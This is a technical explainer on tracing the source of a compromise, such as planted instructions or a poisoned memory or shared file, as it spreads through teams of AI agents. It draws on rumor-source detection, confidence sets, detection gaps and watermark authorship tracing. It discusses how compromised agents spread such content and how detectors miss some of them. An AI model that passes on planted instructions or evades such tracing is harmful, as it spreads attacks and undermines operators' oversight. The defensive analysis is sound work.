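Teams of AI agents are usually small, and their networks have boundaries. We can still calculate exact answers for simple arrangements if we keep the SI model, give every agent the same prior probability of being the source, and assume the investigator looks when a fixed number of agents are compromised. Fixing the number means the outbreak's size gives no information about the source. If the investigator looked at a fixed time instead, the size would give some information, because an outbreak that begins at a well-connected agent tends to grow faster.

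The source is easiest to find in a one-way pipeline, where each agent sends its output only to the next. As in the one-way version of the row of five, the most upstream compromised agent is certainly the source, regardless of delays or differences in susceptibility. The same rule works for any one-way network without loops, where the source is the only compromised agent that receives messages from no other compromised agent. The rule can fail if the source has already recovered, or if a reviewer at the end of the pipeline returns work to the agent at the start. Returning work creates a loop, and once every agent in the loop is compromised, any of them could have been the source.

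In a chain where messages travel both ways, the compromise has one open link at each end until it reaches the end of the chain. Each step goes left or right with probability 1/2, and the number of orders that start from a given position is a binomial coefficient. For five compromised agents in the interior of a long chain, the posterior probabilities are

$$\frac{1}{16},\quad \frac{4}{16},\quad \frac{6}{16},\quad \frac{4}{16},\quad \frac{1}{16}.$$

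The middle agent is the best guess, with a probability of 37.5%. Tan and Yu give the general expression for an odd number of agents, $2t+1$, as

$$\binom{2t}{t}\Big/\,2^{2t}.$$

With 101 compromised agents, the source can be found about 8% of the time. The snapshot still narrows the search, because the source is within ten places of the middle about 96% of the time.

If every agent in a group can write to every other, each of the $n$ compromised agents has a probability of $1/n$ of being the source, as with the folder that all five agents read equally often. No algorithm can find the source more often than that without another record, such as arrival times.

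### Why the hub is a poor suspect

Many systems have an orchestrator that exchanges messages with $m$ other agents, which have no links to one another. Suppose the orchestrator and $k$ of the others are compromised. The orchestrator seems the most likely source because it has a link to every other compromised agent.

If the orchestrator was the source, it spread the compromise to $k$ of its $m$ contacts at random, so the probability of this particular set is $1/\binom{m}{k}$. If one of the compromised outer agents was the source, its only link led to the orchestrator, which then reached $k-1$ of the remaining $m-1$ agents. The probability of the set is then $1/\binom{m-1}{k-1}$. Dividing the second by the first gives

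$$\frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{m-1}{k-1}} = \frac{m}{k}.$$

Each compromised outer agent is therefore $m/k$ times as likely to be the source as the orchestrator. With ten outer agents, four of them compromised, the ratio is 2.5, and the posterior probability of being the source is 9% for the orchestrator and 23% for each of the four.

The orchestrator's posterior probability of being the source is always $1/(m+1)$, the same as its prior. Any outbreak that has reached two or more agents includes the orchestrator, wherever it began, so finding the orchestrator compromised is no evidence that it was the source. The snapshot only rules out the clean outer agents and shifts their probability to the compromised outer agents. When all ten outer agents are compromised, all eleven agents are equally likely to be the source.

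Plain rumor centrality gets this wrong. It counts 4! = 24 orders in which the compromise could have spread from the orchestrator and 3! = 6 from each compromised outer agent, so it ranks the orchestrator first, though the orchestrator is the source only 9% of the time. The method treats every agent as if it had the same number of links. If an outer agent had ten links, spread along only one of them would count against that agent being the source, but each outer agent here has only one link.

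Shah and Zaman recognised that their count favours well-connected nodes and proposed a correction, which multiplies it by the probability of one representative order. If $d_i$ is the number of links of the $i$-th agent in that order, the number of open links after $k$ infections is

$$d_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k}(d_i - 2).$$

The representative order is breadth-first, with the suspect's neighbours first, then their neighbours, and so on. The correction gives 24/(10 × 9 × 8 × 7), or 1/210, for the orchestrator and 6/(1 × 9 × 8 × 7), or 1/84, for a compromised outer agent. These likelihoods are exact because all orders from the same suspect are equally probable in this network. In most networks they are not, so the correction is only approximate.

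A hub is sometimes the most likely source. In an example from Shah and Zaman, a hub has four compromised neighbours, each with one further link to a clean agent. Plain rumor centrality makes the hub four times as likely as any one neighbour to be the source. The corrected ratio, which is again exact, is two. The hub is more likely because a neighbour that was the source could also have compromised the clean agent it was linked to, and the snapshot shows that this didn't happen. An investigator therefore needs to know the links to clean agents as well as those among the compromised ones.

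A dead end can also make rumor centrality pick an agent that isn't the most likely source. Suppose that, of the five numbered agents, agent 3 is linked only to agent 1, while the others still have three links each. Tan and Yu use the same network, with different labels, to show the effect of a boundary. The permitted orders haven't changed, so agent 2 still has the highest count. But the orders are no longer equally probable, and the likelihoods become 34/720 for agent 2, 40/720 for agent 1 and 7/720 each for agents 4 and 5. Tan and Yu conclude that agent 1 is the most likely source. They give no figure for agent 3, but the same calculation puts it at 60/720, the highest. The dead end raises agent 3's likelihood in the same way as it did for agent A at the end of the row of five. Agent 3 is therefore the most likely source, with a posterior of 41%, even though it has the fewest permitted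 orders.

The distortion matters most in small outbreaks. For a row of compromised agents with a dead end on one side, Tan and Yu prove that as the row gets longer, the middle eventually becomes a more likely source than the dead end. Many teams of agents are too small to benefit from this.

### Networks with loops

In a network with loops, a compromise can reach the same agent by several routes. Only the first arrival counts, so the compromise still spreads along a tree, but the investigator doesn't know which one. Shah and Zaman assume that it reached every agent through the fewest possible links. For each suspect, they build this breadth-first tree, count the permitted orders on it, and apply the correction for unequal numbers of links.

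A compromise does not always take the shortest route from the source to an agent. Zhan and colleagues note that it does when every link has the same fixed delay, but that random delays and failed attempts can send it along a longer route. For example, an agent that rarely gets a turn may be linked directly to the source and still receive the compromise through two busier agents.

Simulations on large networks show how much this reduces accuracy. Shah and Zaman let a rumour reach 400 nodes in each of several networks, so a random guess among those nodes would be right 0.25% of the time. Rumor centrality identified the source in 16% of outbreaks on a small-world network, which combines tight local clusters with a few long-range links, and in 3% on a map of the US power grid. Choosing the node with the smallest total distance to the others was correct in 2% of outbreaks on the small-world network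 and 0% on the power grid. The correction for unequal links improved the detection rate on an artificial network with strong hubs and on a map of the Internet, but produced larger errors on the small-world network and the power grid, where nodes differ less in their number of links.

Loops can also destroy information that no choice of tree would recover. Shah, Dehmamy and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Patient Zero*, consider three nodes joined in a triangle, each with an infected branch leading outwards. The same pattern could have started from any of the three. For a random network in which any two nodes have a link with probability $p$, they put the highest possible accuracy at

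$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}(1-p)^{\binom{|G_I|\,p}{2}},$$

where $|G_I|$ is the number of infected nodes. The power of $(1-p)$ approximates the chance that the source is not part of an infected triangle. If it is, they assume that the best guess is right a third of the time. In a network of 100 nodes with about nine links each, the formula gives 63% once half the nodes are infected.

This is better read as a rough estimate than as a strict ceiling, because a pattern that could have come from any of three nodes may still be much more probable from one of them, for example if its branch extends further than the others. *Source Localization in Networks* (Zhu and Ying, 2015) proves that loops need not prevent finding the source while an outbreak is young. In the paper's model, time passes in steps, and each newly infected node makes one attempt to infect each neighbour. The method looks for the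 node with the shortest distance to its farthest infected node. If several nodes tie, it generally prefers the one with the most links at the outer edge of the outbreak.

In a large random network of $n$ nodes with $\mu$ links each on average, it takes roughly $\log n/\log\mu$ steps to get from one node to any other. If the outbreak has lasted less than about two thirds of that number of steps, the method finds the source with a probability that tends to 1 as the network grows. Once the outbreak has lasted $\log n/\log\mu$ steps, rounded up, plus two more, every method's probability of finding the source tends to 0. With a million nodes and an average of 100 links each, $\log n/\log\mu$ is 3, so the first result covers outbreaks that have lasted one step, and the second covers those that have lasted five or more steps.

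These results describe the limit of very large networks, so the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to a team of twenty agents. They show why the constant 25–31% success rate for regular trees is too optimistic for finite networks. An infinite tree never runs out of clean agents, so the outbreak always has an edge that contains some information about where it began. That edge disappears in a finite, well-connected network, because the whole network is compromised within a few steps.

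### What learned estimators add

A more recent approach trains a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly updates a set of numbers using those of its neighbours. Researchers simulate many outbreaks from known sources on the network being studied, and the model learns to estimate from a snapshot the probability that each node is the source. Shah and colleagues were among the first to try this.

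In *Graph Neural Networks for Source Detection*, Sterchi, Brack and Hilfiker (2026) set out to challenge the use of these models for finding the source, but their results supported it. They compared four designs with older methods on six networks of contacts among people or dolphins. They simulated outbreaks with the SIR model and took the snapshot when about 40% of nodes were infected on average. A method succeeded if the source was among its five top-ranked nodes, which is much easier than naming the source outright. The table shows results for four methods: choosing at random among the nodes the outbreak had reached, choosing the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths, estimating likelihoods from simulations, and using the best neural network, an adapted version of the 2020 design.

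| Network | Nodes | Average links | Random | Most central | Simulated likelihood | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 34 | 4.5 | 39% | 55% | 66% | 73% |
| Iceland | 75 | 3.0 | 27% | 37% | 51% | 58% |
| Dolphins | 62 | 5.1 | 33% | 43% | 51% | 60% |
| Fraternity | 58 | 33.3 | 42% | 52% | 55% | 57% |
| Workplace | 92 | 16.4 | 38% | 46% | 49% | 56% |
| High school | 327 | 35.6 | 38% | 46% | 46% | 48% |

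The neural network beats a random choice by 27 to 34 percentage points in the three sparse networks and by 10 to 18 in the three dense ones. This fits the theory, since a dense network is closer to a fully connected one, where the advantage would be zero.

The random column also shows that many of the successes were easy. If every high-school outbreak had reached 40% of the 327 students, five random picks would have included the source about 4% of the time. They included it 38% of the time only because many outbreaks died out after reaching a handful of students. These averages therefore overstate how well the methods would do in a large outbreak. However, on the karate-club network, where Sterchi and colleagues break the results down by outbreak size, most of the neural network's advantage came from medium and large outbreaks.

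Accuracy fell on all six networks as the snapshot was taken later in the outbreak, but it levelled off above the random baseline, so a late snapshot still had some value. This may be partly because nodes could recover in these outbreaks. In one detailed example, the neural network favoured nodes that had already recovered, which makes sense because nodes infected early have had more time to recover. Recovery is a weaker clue with AI agents, because an agent that an operator has wiped may just be the first one somebody noticed.

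The neural network's probabilities also reflected its uncertainty fairly well. On the high-school network, it spread 90% of its probability over an average of 96 students. The method based on simulated likelihoods put 90% on an average of fewer than two, yet the source was among its top five candidates in only 46% of outbreaks. An investigator who trusted that method's probabilities would usually be confident about the wrong students.

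Several earlier papers, including the one by Shah and colleagues, describe their neural networks as independent of any model of spread because the user doesn't have to enter an infection rate. Sterchi and colleagues object that the simulated outbreaks used for training already contain such a model. Moderate mistakes in that model may be tolerable. When they trained on outbreaks of widely varying length, up to four times the true length, accuracy fell on most networks, but the neural network remained the best of the three methods they compared. Varying the infection rate around its true value generally had a modest effect. They did not test the larger departures measured in AI agents, such as agents that resist a particular instruction however often they receive it, or a shared file that infects fourteen readers. A neural network could learn to allow for these only if the people who simulate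 its training outbreaks know to include them.

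## How short a list of suspects can be guaranteed to contain the source?

The best single guess from a snapshot is often wrong but tends to be near the source, so an investigator who can name several agents is much more likely to include the source. A confidence set is a list of suspects that contains the source with at least a stated probability, $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the list misses the source in at most one outbreak in ten.

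One way to build the list is to include every agent within a certain number of links of the rumor center. Khim and Loh (2015) analyse this method in *Confidence Sets for the Source of a Diffusion in Regular Trees* and derive how branch sizes behave in a large outbreak. For a regular tree with three links per agent, their formulas for branch sizes give the following results.

| Agents included | Length of list | Chance that it contains the source |
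|---|---|---|
| Rumor center only | 1 | 25% |
| Within one link | 4 | 66% |
| Within two links | 10 | 88% |
| Within three links | 22 | 97% |

These are limits for very large outbreaks, so a list of 22 works about as well for a million compromised agents as for a thousand. Listing the 22 agents with the highest rumor centrality does at least as well, because on a regular tree, ranking suspects by rumor centrality is the same as ranking them by likelihood.

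### How the length depends on the required certainty

*Finding Adam in random growing trees* (Bubeck, Devroye and Lugosi, 2014) gave the first proof that such lists exist. It studied trees that grow by one node at a time. In uniform attachment, each new node is equally likely to link to any existing node. In preferential attachment, the chance that it links to a given node is proportional to the number of links that node already has. The investigator sees the finished tree, but not the order in which nodes joined, and looks for the first node.

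Uniform attachment also describes a compromise in a fully connected group, where every compromised agent is equally likely to compromise the next one. The tree then shows which pairs of agents passed the compromise between them, which a snapshot does not show.

The table gives the list lengths that the first proofs guaranteed and the best possible lengths. The letter $c$ stands for a different constant in each entry.

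| Growing tree | Length in the first proofs | Best possible order |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attachment | $\exp\left(c\,\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\log\log(1/\varepsilon)}\right)$ | $\exp\left(c\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}\right)$ |
| Regular, three or more links | $c/\varepsilon$, improved to slower growth than $1/\varepsilon$ | $\exp\left(c\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}\right)$ |
| Preferential attachment | $c\,\log^2(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^4$ | $c/\varepsilon$ |

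None of these lengths depends on the size of the tree. Khim and Loh proved both results in the middle row of the first column. Addario-Berry, Fontaine and colleagues (2024) found the best possible order for uniform attachment and regular trees, in *Optimal root recovery for uniform attachment trees and d-regular growing trees*.

The difference between the two best possible orders matters when the investigator wants to be very sure. If every constant were 1, raising the certainty from 90% to 99% to 99.9% would lengthen the list from about 5 to 9 to 14 names on the first two kinds of tree, but from 10 to 100 to 1,000 under preferential attachment. *Inference on the History of a Randomly Growing Tree* (2020) found the same contrast in simulations, where lists grew much faster with the confidence level under preferential attachment.

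The theorems are a poor guide to how many names the list needs. When each agent has three links, Khim and Loh's general bound guarantees nothing until the list extends more than 600 links from the rumor center, although a list extending only three links contains the source with 97% probability. An investigator should therefore calculate a list for the network in question instead of using the general bound.

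### Why central agents make a good list

In their simplest proof, Bubeck and colleagues rank the agents in a uniform attachment tree by the size of each agent's largest branch, smallest first. They show that the source usually ranks near the top, while agents that joined late usually don't.

Cutting the link between the first two agents splits the tree into two parts, and in a large tree each part's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The source's largest branch can't be bigger than the larger part, so for any small number $\delta$, the probability that this branch holds more than a fraction $1-\delta$ of the tree is at most $2\delta$.

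Now cut every link among the first $K$ agents, which leaves $K$ parts. An agent that joined later sits inside one part, and from its position all the other parts lie along a single branch. That branch can hold less than $1-\delta$ of the tree only if the agent's own part holds more than $\delta$. The probability that any of the $K$ parts is that large is at most $K(1-\delta)^{K-1}$. A list of $K$ names therefore misses the source with probability at most

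$$2\delta + K(1-\delta)^{K-1}.$$

With $\delta = 0.045$ and $K = 220$, this is just under 10%, so 220 names give 90% certainty in any large tree.

Ranking by rumor centrality allows a shorter list because it uses the sizes of all the branches. Addario-Berry and colleagues first show that branches holding at least a third of the tree rarely begin far from the source, and then that the source's rumor centrality is rarely a tiny fraction of the highest one. Finally, once a branch holds less than a third of the tree, each further step into it multiplies rumor centrality by $T/(n-T)$, which is less than one half, so few agents in a small branch can outrank the source.

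The list can't be much shorter, because a compromise can spread in a way that makes its source look unlikely. Bubeck and colleagues consider one that travels down a chain of about $10\log K$ agents and then spreads only from the far end. When $K+1$ agents are compromised, the source ranks last, so a list of $K$ names misses it. The probability of this is at least $\tfrac12\exp(-30\log^2 K)$. Setting this bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $K$ gives the square root in the table.

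### Where no short list exists

On a line or in a fully connected group, the list has to grow with the outbreak. The next table shows how many names the list needs to have a 90% chance of containing the source, assuming that the outbreak on the line has not reached either end.

| Network | 101 agents compromised | 10,001 agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Regular tree, three links per agent | 22 or fewer | 22 or fewer |
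| Line | 17 | 165 |
| Fully connected group | 91 | 9,001 |

Khim and Loh point out that on a line, the source's distance from the middle of the infected agents behaves like a random walk, so it typically grows with the square root of the number of infections. As infections increase, the middle agent's chance of being the source shrinks to zero. No other agent is more likely to be the source, so the chance that a list of any fixed length contains it also shrinks to zero.

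In a fully connected group, all $n$ compromised agents are equally likely to be the source, so a list with a 90% chance of containing it has to include 90% of them. If we also knew which pairs of agents passed the compromise between them, the list could have a fixed length that doesn't grow with $n$, even if we didn't know the direction or the order. This is because those pairs form a uniform attachment tree, for which such a list exists.

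In an uneven network, a list built around the most central agents can miss the source. Khim and Loh join two regular trees by one link and start an outbreak in the tree with fewer links per agent. Once the outbreak crosses over, it grows so much faster on the other side that the most central agents can be arbitrarily far from the source. Khim and Loh solve this by making a separate list for each tree and combining the two, which takes more names for the same certainty. The same problem could arise when a small team of agents passes a compromise to a much more densely connected one.

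### Links that did not carry the compromise

An investigator often can't tell which links the compromise travelled along. Suppose the message logs in a fully connected group of agents don't record times, and the investigator draws a link between every pair that exchanged the planted text. Some of these messages compromised a clean agent, and others passed between agents that were both already compromised. Links from the second kind of message create loops in what would otherwise be a tree.

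Two papers from July 2026 prove that a list of fixed length can still work. In *Finding Adam in noisy trees*, Devroye, Lugosi and Maitra (2026) take a uniform attachment tree of $n$ nodes and add a link between each pair with probability $p$. They prove that if $p$ is small compared with $\log n/n$, a list with length of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ contains the first node with probability $1-\varepsilon$. This confirms a conjecture by Crane and Xu, whose own guarantee allowed the list to grow almost as fast as $n^{0.8}$, which is about 63,000 when $n$ is a million.

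The method relies on early nodes having had more time to collect links. They typically have about $\log n$ links, far more than a typical node gets from the random additions. Devroye and colleagues keep only the nodes whose number of links exceeds a chosen fraction of $\log n$. In a large network, the largest remaining connected piece is almost certainly a tree containing the first node. The researchers then rank the nodes in this piece by the size of their largest branch.

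In *Subcritical percolation and network archaeology on random recursive tree substrate networks*, Bhamidi and Sakanaveeti (2026) delete links at random instead. If nodes have $\lambda$ extra links on average, each link survives with a probability below both $1/(\lambda+2)$ and $1/3$. With two extra links per node, for example, fewer than a quarter of the links remain. The list then combines the most central nodes from several of the largest pieces. Their proof covers only networks where the average number of extra links stays fixed as the network grows, whereas Devroye and colleagues allow it to increase slowly.

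Both results are hard to apply to today's teams of agents. Filtering by number of links requires a large $\log n$, but $\log n$ is only about 3 for twenty agents and 14 for a million. The proofs also assume that extra links appear at random, but agents working on the same task exchange many messages with one another. A relay that joined late but wrote to everyone would pass the filter as easily as an early agent.

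### Starting with fewer suspects

Knowing which agents could have been first can improve the odds considerably. If only agents that read outside material could have picked up the compromise, the others are not suspects, however central they are. Dong, Zhang and Tan (2013), in *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects*, assume that the source is equally likely to be any of $k$ known suspects. When the suspects form a connected group in a regular tree with three links per agent, the best guess in a large outbreak is right with probability

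$$\frac{k+1}{2k}.$$

This is 75% for two suspects, 60% for five and 55% for ten, compared with 25% when every agent is a suspect. It never falls below 50%, however many suspects there are.

The formula follows because the best guess is wrong only if a branch leading from the source to another suspect contains more than half of the outbreak. Each suspect next to the source has a 1/4 chance of being on such a branch. A connected group of $k$ suspects has $k-1$ links, so each suspect has an average of $2(k-1)/k$ neighbouring suspects. Multiplying this by 1/4 gives an error probability of $(k-1)/(2k)$. Many suspects are at the edge of the group, where they have few neighbours to be confused with.

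The source is also easier to identify when the suspects are farther apart. With two suspects, the best guess is right 75% of the time if they are directly linked and about 89% of the time if they are two links apart. For a given number of suspects, a connected group is the hardest case. Operators could therefore make a future investigation easier by not directly linking agents that read outside material to one another. On a long line of agents, however, the best guess among $k$ connected suspects is right with probability only slightly above $1/k$.

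All these figures assume that the source is among the suspects. An investigator who considers only agents that browse the web will miss a source that doesn't browse and was compromised by an uploaded file. The reasons for excluding agents should also come from outside the snapshot, because otherwise the investigator counts the same evidence twice.

### Repeated incidents from the same source

An agent with a poisoned memory file may start a new outbreak each time operators clean up the others. If the outbreaks are independent, the investigator can multiply each suspect's likelihoods across them. *Rooting our Rumor Sources in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2015) shows that observing two outbreaks on a regular tree instead of one at least doubles the detection probability, to at least 50% when each agent has three links. The probability after two outbreaks approaches 1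 as the number of links per agent increases. Rácz and Richey note in *Rumor Source Detection With Multiple Observations Under Adaptive Diffusions* that the probability also approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of outbreaks increases.

Observing several outbreaks from the same source helps even in a fully connected group, where one snapshot can't distinguish the source from the other compromised agents. Suppose each outbreak in a group of 21 compromises the source and a random ten of the other twenty agents. After three outbreaks, only 2.5 of those twenty, on average, have been compromised every time, so the list of suspects shrinks from eleven agents to about three or four.

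Under the SI model, once the investigator has the first snapshot, what happens next doesn't depend on where the outbreak began. A later snapshot of the same outbreak therefore adds no information about the source, and can't replace a snapshot of a new outbreak.

Separate outbreaks can also be less informative than they seem. An agent that resists an instruction once will probably resist it every time, so outbreaks may follow the same routes and repeat the same misleading pattern. They may also start at different agents, because one poisoned file can compromise several agents directly. Multiplying likelihoods across such outbreaks could favour an agent that started none of them.

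### Deciding whom to isolate

Most teams of agents are too small for a list of 22 names to be useful. In a small team, the investigator can calculate the posterior and add suspects to the list, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches $1-\varepsilon$. In the earlier example, four of the ten agents other than the orchestrator were compromised. Those four have a combined probability of 91%, so a 90% list leaves out the orchestrator.

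This guarantee holds on average over sources drawn from the prior, so it can fail for a particular agent. It also does not determine how much certainty to require, which depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be.

Suppose operators have reset six compromised agents, A to F, but don't know which was the source. They want to keep the source offline until they have examined it, because whatever compromised it could do so again. Isolating an agent that was not the source costs \$1,000 in lost work. Putting the source back to work costs \$12,000, because the outbreak will start again. The posterior probability of being the source is 40% for A, 25% for B, 15% for C, 10% for D, 6% for E and 4% for F.

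If an agent has probability $p$ of being the source, leaving it running has an expected cost of $12{,}000\,p$, and isolating it has an expected cost of $1{,}000\,(1-p)$. Isolation is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 12{,}000} \approx 7.7\%.$$

The operators should therefore isolate A, B, C and D. The total expected costs confirm this:

| Agents isolated | Chance of including the source | Expected cost |
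|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | \$12,000 |
| A | 40% | \$7,800 |
| A, B | 65% | \$5,550 |
| A, B, C | 80% | \$4,600 |
| A, B, C, D | 90% | \$4,300 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 96% | \$4,520 |
| All six | 100% | \$5,000 |

The best list here happens to be a 90% confidence set, but different costs would give a different list. If missing the source cost \$4,000, the threshold would be 20% and the operators should isolate only A and B. If it cost \$50,000, the threshold would be about 2% and they should isolate all six.

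The cost of isolation can also differ between agents. If A coordinates the team and isolating it unnecessarily would cost \$10,000, its threshold rises to $10{,}000/22{,}000$, or about 45%. The operators should then isolate B, C and D and leave A running, even though A is the most likely source.

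## What is lost when some agents, links or messages are not observed?

Every calculation so far assumes the investigator knows which agents are compromised and which can influence which. In practice, a detector misses some compromised agents, the map of links omits a shared file, or nobody kept the messages. Some of these gaps barely affect the result, while others make the investigator confident about the wrong agent.

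### Compromised agents that no detector flags

In a one-way pipeline, the most upstream compromised agent is certainly the source. Suppose now that a detector flags each compromised agent with probability $q$, independently of the others, and never flags a clean one. The most upstream flagged agent is the source only if the detector caught the source, which has probability $q$. It is at most $j$ steps below the source if the detector caught at least one of the first $j+1$ compromised agents, which has probability

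$$1-(1-q)^{j+1}.$$

With $q = 0.8$, the first flagged agent is the source 80% of the time, and 96% of the time it is either the source or the next agent downstream. So the investigator can make a confidence set from the first flagged agent and the agents just upstream of it.

| Share of compromised agents flagged | Chance that the first flagged agent is the source | Names needed for 90% certainty |
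|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 |
| 80% | 80% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 20% | 11 |

On a two-way chain, missing an agent in the middle of the outbreak does no harm. If the detector flags B and D and agents never recover, C must be compromised too, because the compromise could only travel between them through C. Misses at the two ends shift the apparent middle, but they partly cancel. With 101 compromised agents and $q = 0.8$, the shift is typically less than half a place, which is small compared with the typical distance of about five places between the source and the true middle.

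*Rumor source detection under probabilistic sampling* (Karamchandani and Franceschetti, 2013) studies trees in which each node that has heard a rumour reveals this with probability $p$. On geometric trees, which widen slowly, the paper's estimator performs as well as the best estimator with a complete snapshot, for any $p$ above zero. On regular trees, it can come within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible performance if $p$ is above a threshold.

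Random gaps do little damage because a large random sample preserves proportions. A branch with 30% of the compromised agents will also have about 30% of the flagged ones, so the same agent usually balances the branches. By this argument, any fixed $p$ suffices on a regular tree once the outbreak is large enough, so the threshold probably comes from the method of proof.

The number of flagged agents matters more than their share of the outbreak. If a branch holds 45% of a very large outbreak and 100 agents are flagged, the branch will appear to hold more than half of the outbreak about 13% of the time. With 1,000 flagged agents, this happens less than 0.1% of the time. A team of ten agents is too small to provide either sample.

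### Estimating from the farthest flagged agents

Another estimator, the Jordan center, is the agent whose distance to its farthest flagged agent is smallest. In *A Robust Information Source Estimator with Sparse Observations*, Zhu and Ying (2013) prove that on an infinite tree, the Jordan center is within a fixed distance of the source with high probability, however large the outbreak. Their model allows agents to recover and allows rates to vary across links and agents. The proof requires that every agent have at least two onward links, and that the smallest number of onward links multiplied by the lowest chance of transmission per step exceed 1.

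The estimator works because a compromise advances at most one link per step. In a large outbreak, some chains of infection advance at every step, so they reach about equally far in different directions. A few flagged agents near the ends of these chains are enough to locate the middle of the outbreak. In Zhu and Ying's simulations on trees with five links per node, between 1% and 10% of infected nodes reported their infection. The average error stopped improving at about 6%, or at most 18 reporting nodes in outbreaks of 100 to 300. Accounting for how fast each link transmits made the estimates worse, so an investigator who doesn't know these speeds loses little.

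Guaranteeing that the estimate is within a fixed distance of the source is of little use for a small team, where every agent may be within two links of every other. The Jordan center can also be a bad guess. If an orchestrator has ten outer agents and the detector flags at least two of them, the Jordan center is always the orchestrator, which is the source only 9% of the time.

Luo, Tay and Leng (2013), in *How to Identify an Infection Source with Limited Observations*, arrive at the same estimator for the SI model. They exclude dead ends like these outer agents by requiring every node to have at least two links. Their other main condition helps with a practical question, which is whether to treat an unflagged agent as clean. Suppose a compromised agent has had one chance to infect its neighbour, with success probability $p$. The neighbour is clean with probability $1-p$, and compromised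 but unflagged with probability $p(1-q)$. Clean is at least as likely if

$$q \ge 2 - \frac{1}{p}.$$

When the spread rate per round, $p$, is at most one half, an unflagged neighbour of a compromised agent is always at least as likely to be clean as compromised after one round. At higher rates, this depends on how many compromised agents the detector catches. Xie and colleagues fitted a rate of 0.92 to a chain of agents, and at that rate the detector would have to catch 91% of compromised agents for this to hold. With a detector that catches 80%, an unflagged neighbour has a 70% chance of being compromised after one round.

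For networks with loops, Luo and colleagues developed an approximate method and tested it on a power grid, a small-world network and part of Facebook, with 10% to 100% of infected nodes visible. In almost all cases, its average error was smaller than that of three standard centrality measures.

If a source can't be found from a complete snapshot, it can't be found from a partial one either, because an investigator with the complete snapshot could always discard part of it. The impossibility result that Zhu and Ying proved for older outbreaks in random networks therefore still applies when the snapshot is partial. Their guarantee for younger outbreaks assumes a complete snapshot, so it may not hold for a partial one.

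### Gaps that depend on the agent's role

The 2013 guarantee from Zhu and Ying also requires unbiased sampling. In any sufficiently large group of infected nodes, it must be very likely that at least one reports. This condition holds when reports are missing independently at random. If reports can be missing in any pattern, the estimate can be arbitrarily far from the source. For example, if only a small cluster of agents at the outer edge of the outbreak reports, the estimate lands in or beside that cluster, so its error grows as the outbreak spreads.

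Detectors for AI agents can easily create such gaps. Suppose A is at the top of a five-agent pipeline and only writes plans, while the other agents run commands. A detector that looks for harmful commands never flags A, but flags each of the others with probability 0.8 when they are compromised. A is the source, and B is the most upstream agent that the detector flags. An investigator who assumes that the detector works equally well on every agent calculates an 83% probability that B is the source and a 17% probability that A is. If the same thing happens in three separate outbreaks, B's probability rises to 99%.

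More data has made the investigator more confident in the wrong answer. With the correct detection rates, A and B are equally likely sources, because the detector would not flag A whether or not it was compromised. Operators could measure these rates in advance by planting a harmless test instruction in each agent and counting how often the detector flags it.

Gaps in the observations can also help find the source when they depend on the compromise. For example, a search for a message's original wording mostly misses the later agents, so the agents it flags are concentrated near the source.

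### Links missing from the map

Zhan and colleagues distinguish the contacts that could transmit an infection, those that did, and the network the investigator has on record. For AI agents, the record is often a log of messages, which shows no link between two agents when one saves a note to shared memory and the other retrieves it a week later.

A single missing link can make an investigator certain of the wrong source. Suppose a pipeline runs from agent A to agent E. At the end of each job, E writes lessons from it in a notes file, which B reads at the start of the next job. A compromise begins at D, passes to E, and spreads through the file to B and then C. The investigator finds B, C, D and E compromised. If the investigator's map shows only messages and omits the file, B must be the source. Once the file is on the map, these four agents form a loop, and with an even prior each has a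 25% chance of being the source.

This snapshot gives the investigator no reason to suspect a missing link, because it fits the incomplete map perfectly. Other snapshots do, such as one where the detector flags B and D in a two-way row but not C. The investigator should then examine C directly and, if it is clean and has never been reset, look for a hidden link or a second origin.

The remedy is to add every shared file and memory store to the map as its own point, with arrows from the agents that wrote to it and to the agents that read it. If reads and writes weren't logged, access permissions can be used instead. Six agents that can all read and write in one folder then have 30 possible one-way links between them. Many of these links will never have been used, so the list of suspects gets longer. But extra links never remove a suspect that could already have reached every compromised agent,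 so they are a smaller problem than a missing link, which can remove the source from the list.

### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

Sometimes the only surviving evidence is a finished document that several agents wrote together. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing, which puts a hidden statistical mark in each agent's writing.

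A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a score. Each agent has a secret key. Before the model picks a token, the method shuffles the vocabulary in a way that depends on the key and the preceding text, then slightly raises some scores and lowers others in a pattern set by the key. The text reads normally, but the agent picks the favoured tokens a little more often than it would by chance.

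An auditor who has all the keys can repeat the shuffles. For each agent $a$, the auditor gives the token at position $j$ a value $x_j(a)$, which measures how well it fits that agent's pattern, and averages this over a window of $w$ tokens:

$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a).$$

The true author should have the highest average. The auditor cuts the text wherever the agent with the highest average changes, and assigns each passage to the agent that leads in it. A window of 64 tokens worked best. Shorter windows are noisier, and longer ones blur the boundaries between authors.

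Nian and colleagues tested the method on teams of four to six agents arranged in stars, chains and trees, with 484 samples per arrangement.

| Method | Tokens assigned to the right agent |
|---|---|
| Asking a language model to work it out from the text | 19–32% |
| Comparing the text with each agent's first reply | 73–77% |
| Two earlier marking methods, with one key per agent | 74–84% |
| Implicit Execution Tracing | 82–87% |

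The comparison with first replies works surprisingly well without any marks, but it requires a known sample of each agent's writing. Registering extra keys for agents that wrote nothing barely lowered accuracy, from 86.3% with 4 keys to 86.0% with 12.

The recovered authorship also helped identify which agent caused a failure. When the researchers removed agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, three standard procedures identified the responsible agent at most 4% of the time. Restoring the names from the marks raised the rate to 22–24%, compared with 35–54% for the original transcripts.

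The method works only if operators set it up in advance. Every agent has to apply its own mark honestly, and the auditor needs a register of all the keys. The method does not address forged or suppressed marks.

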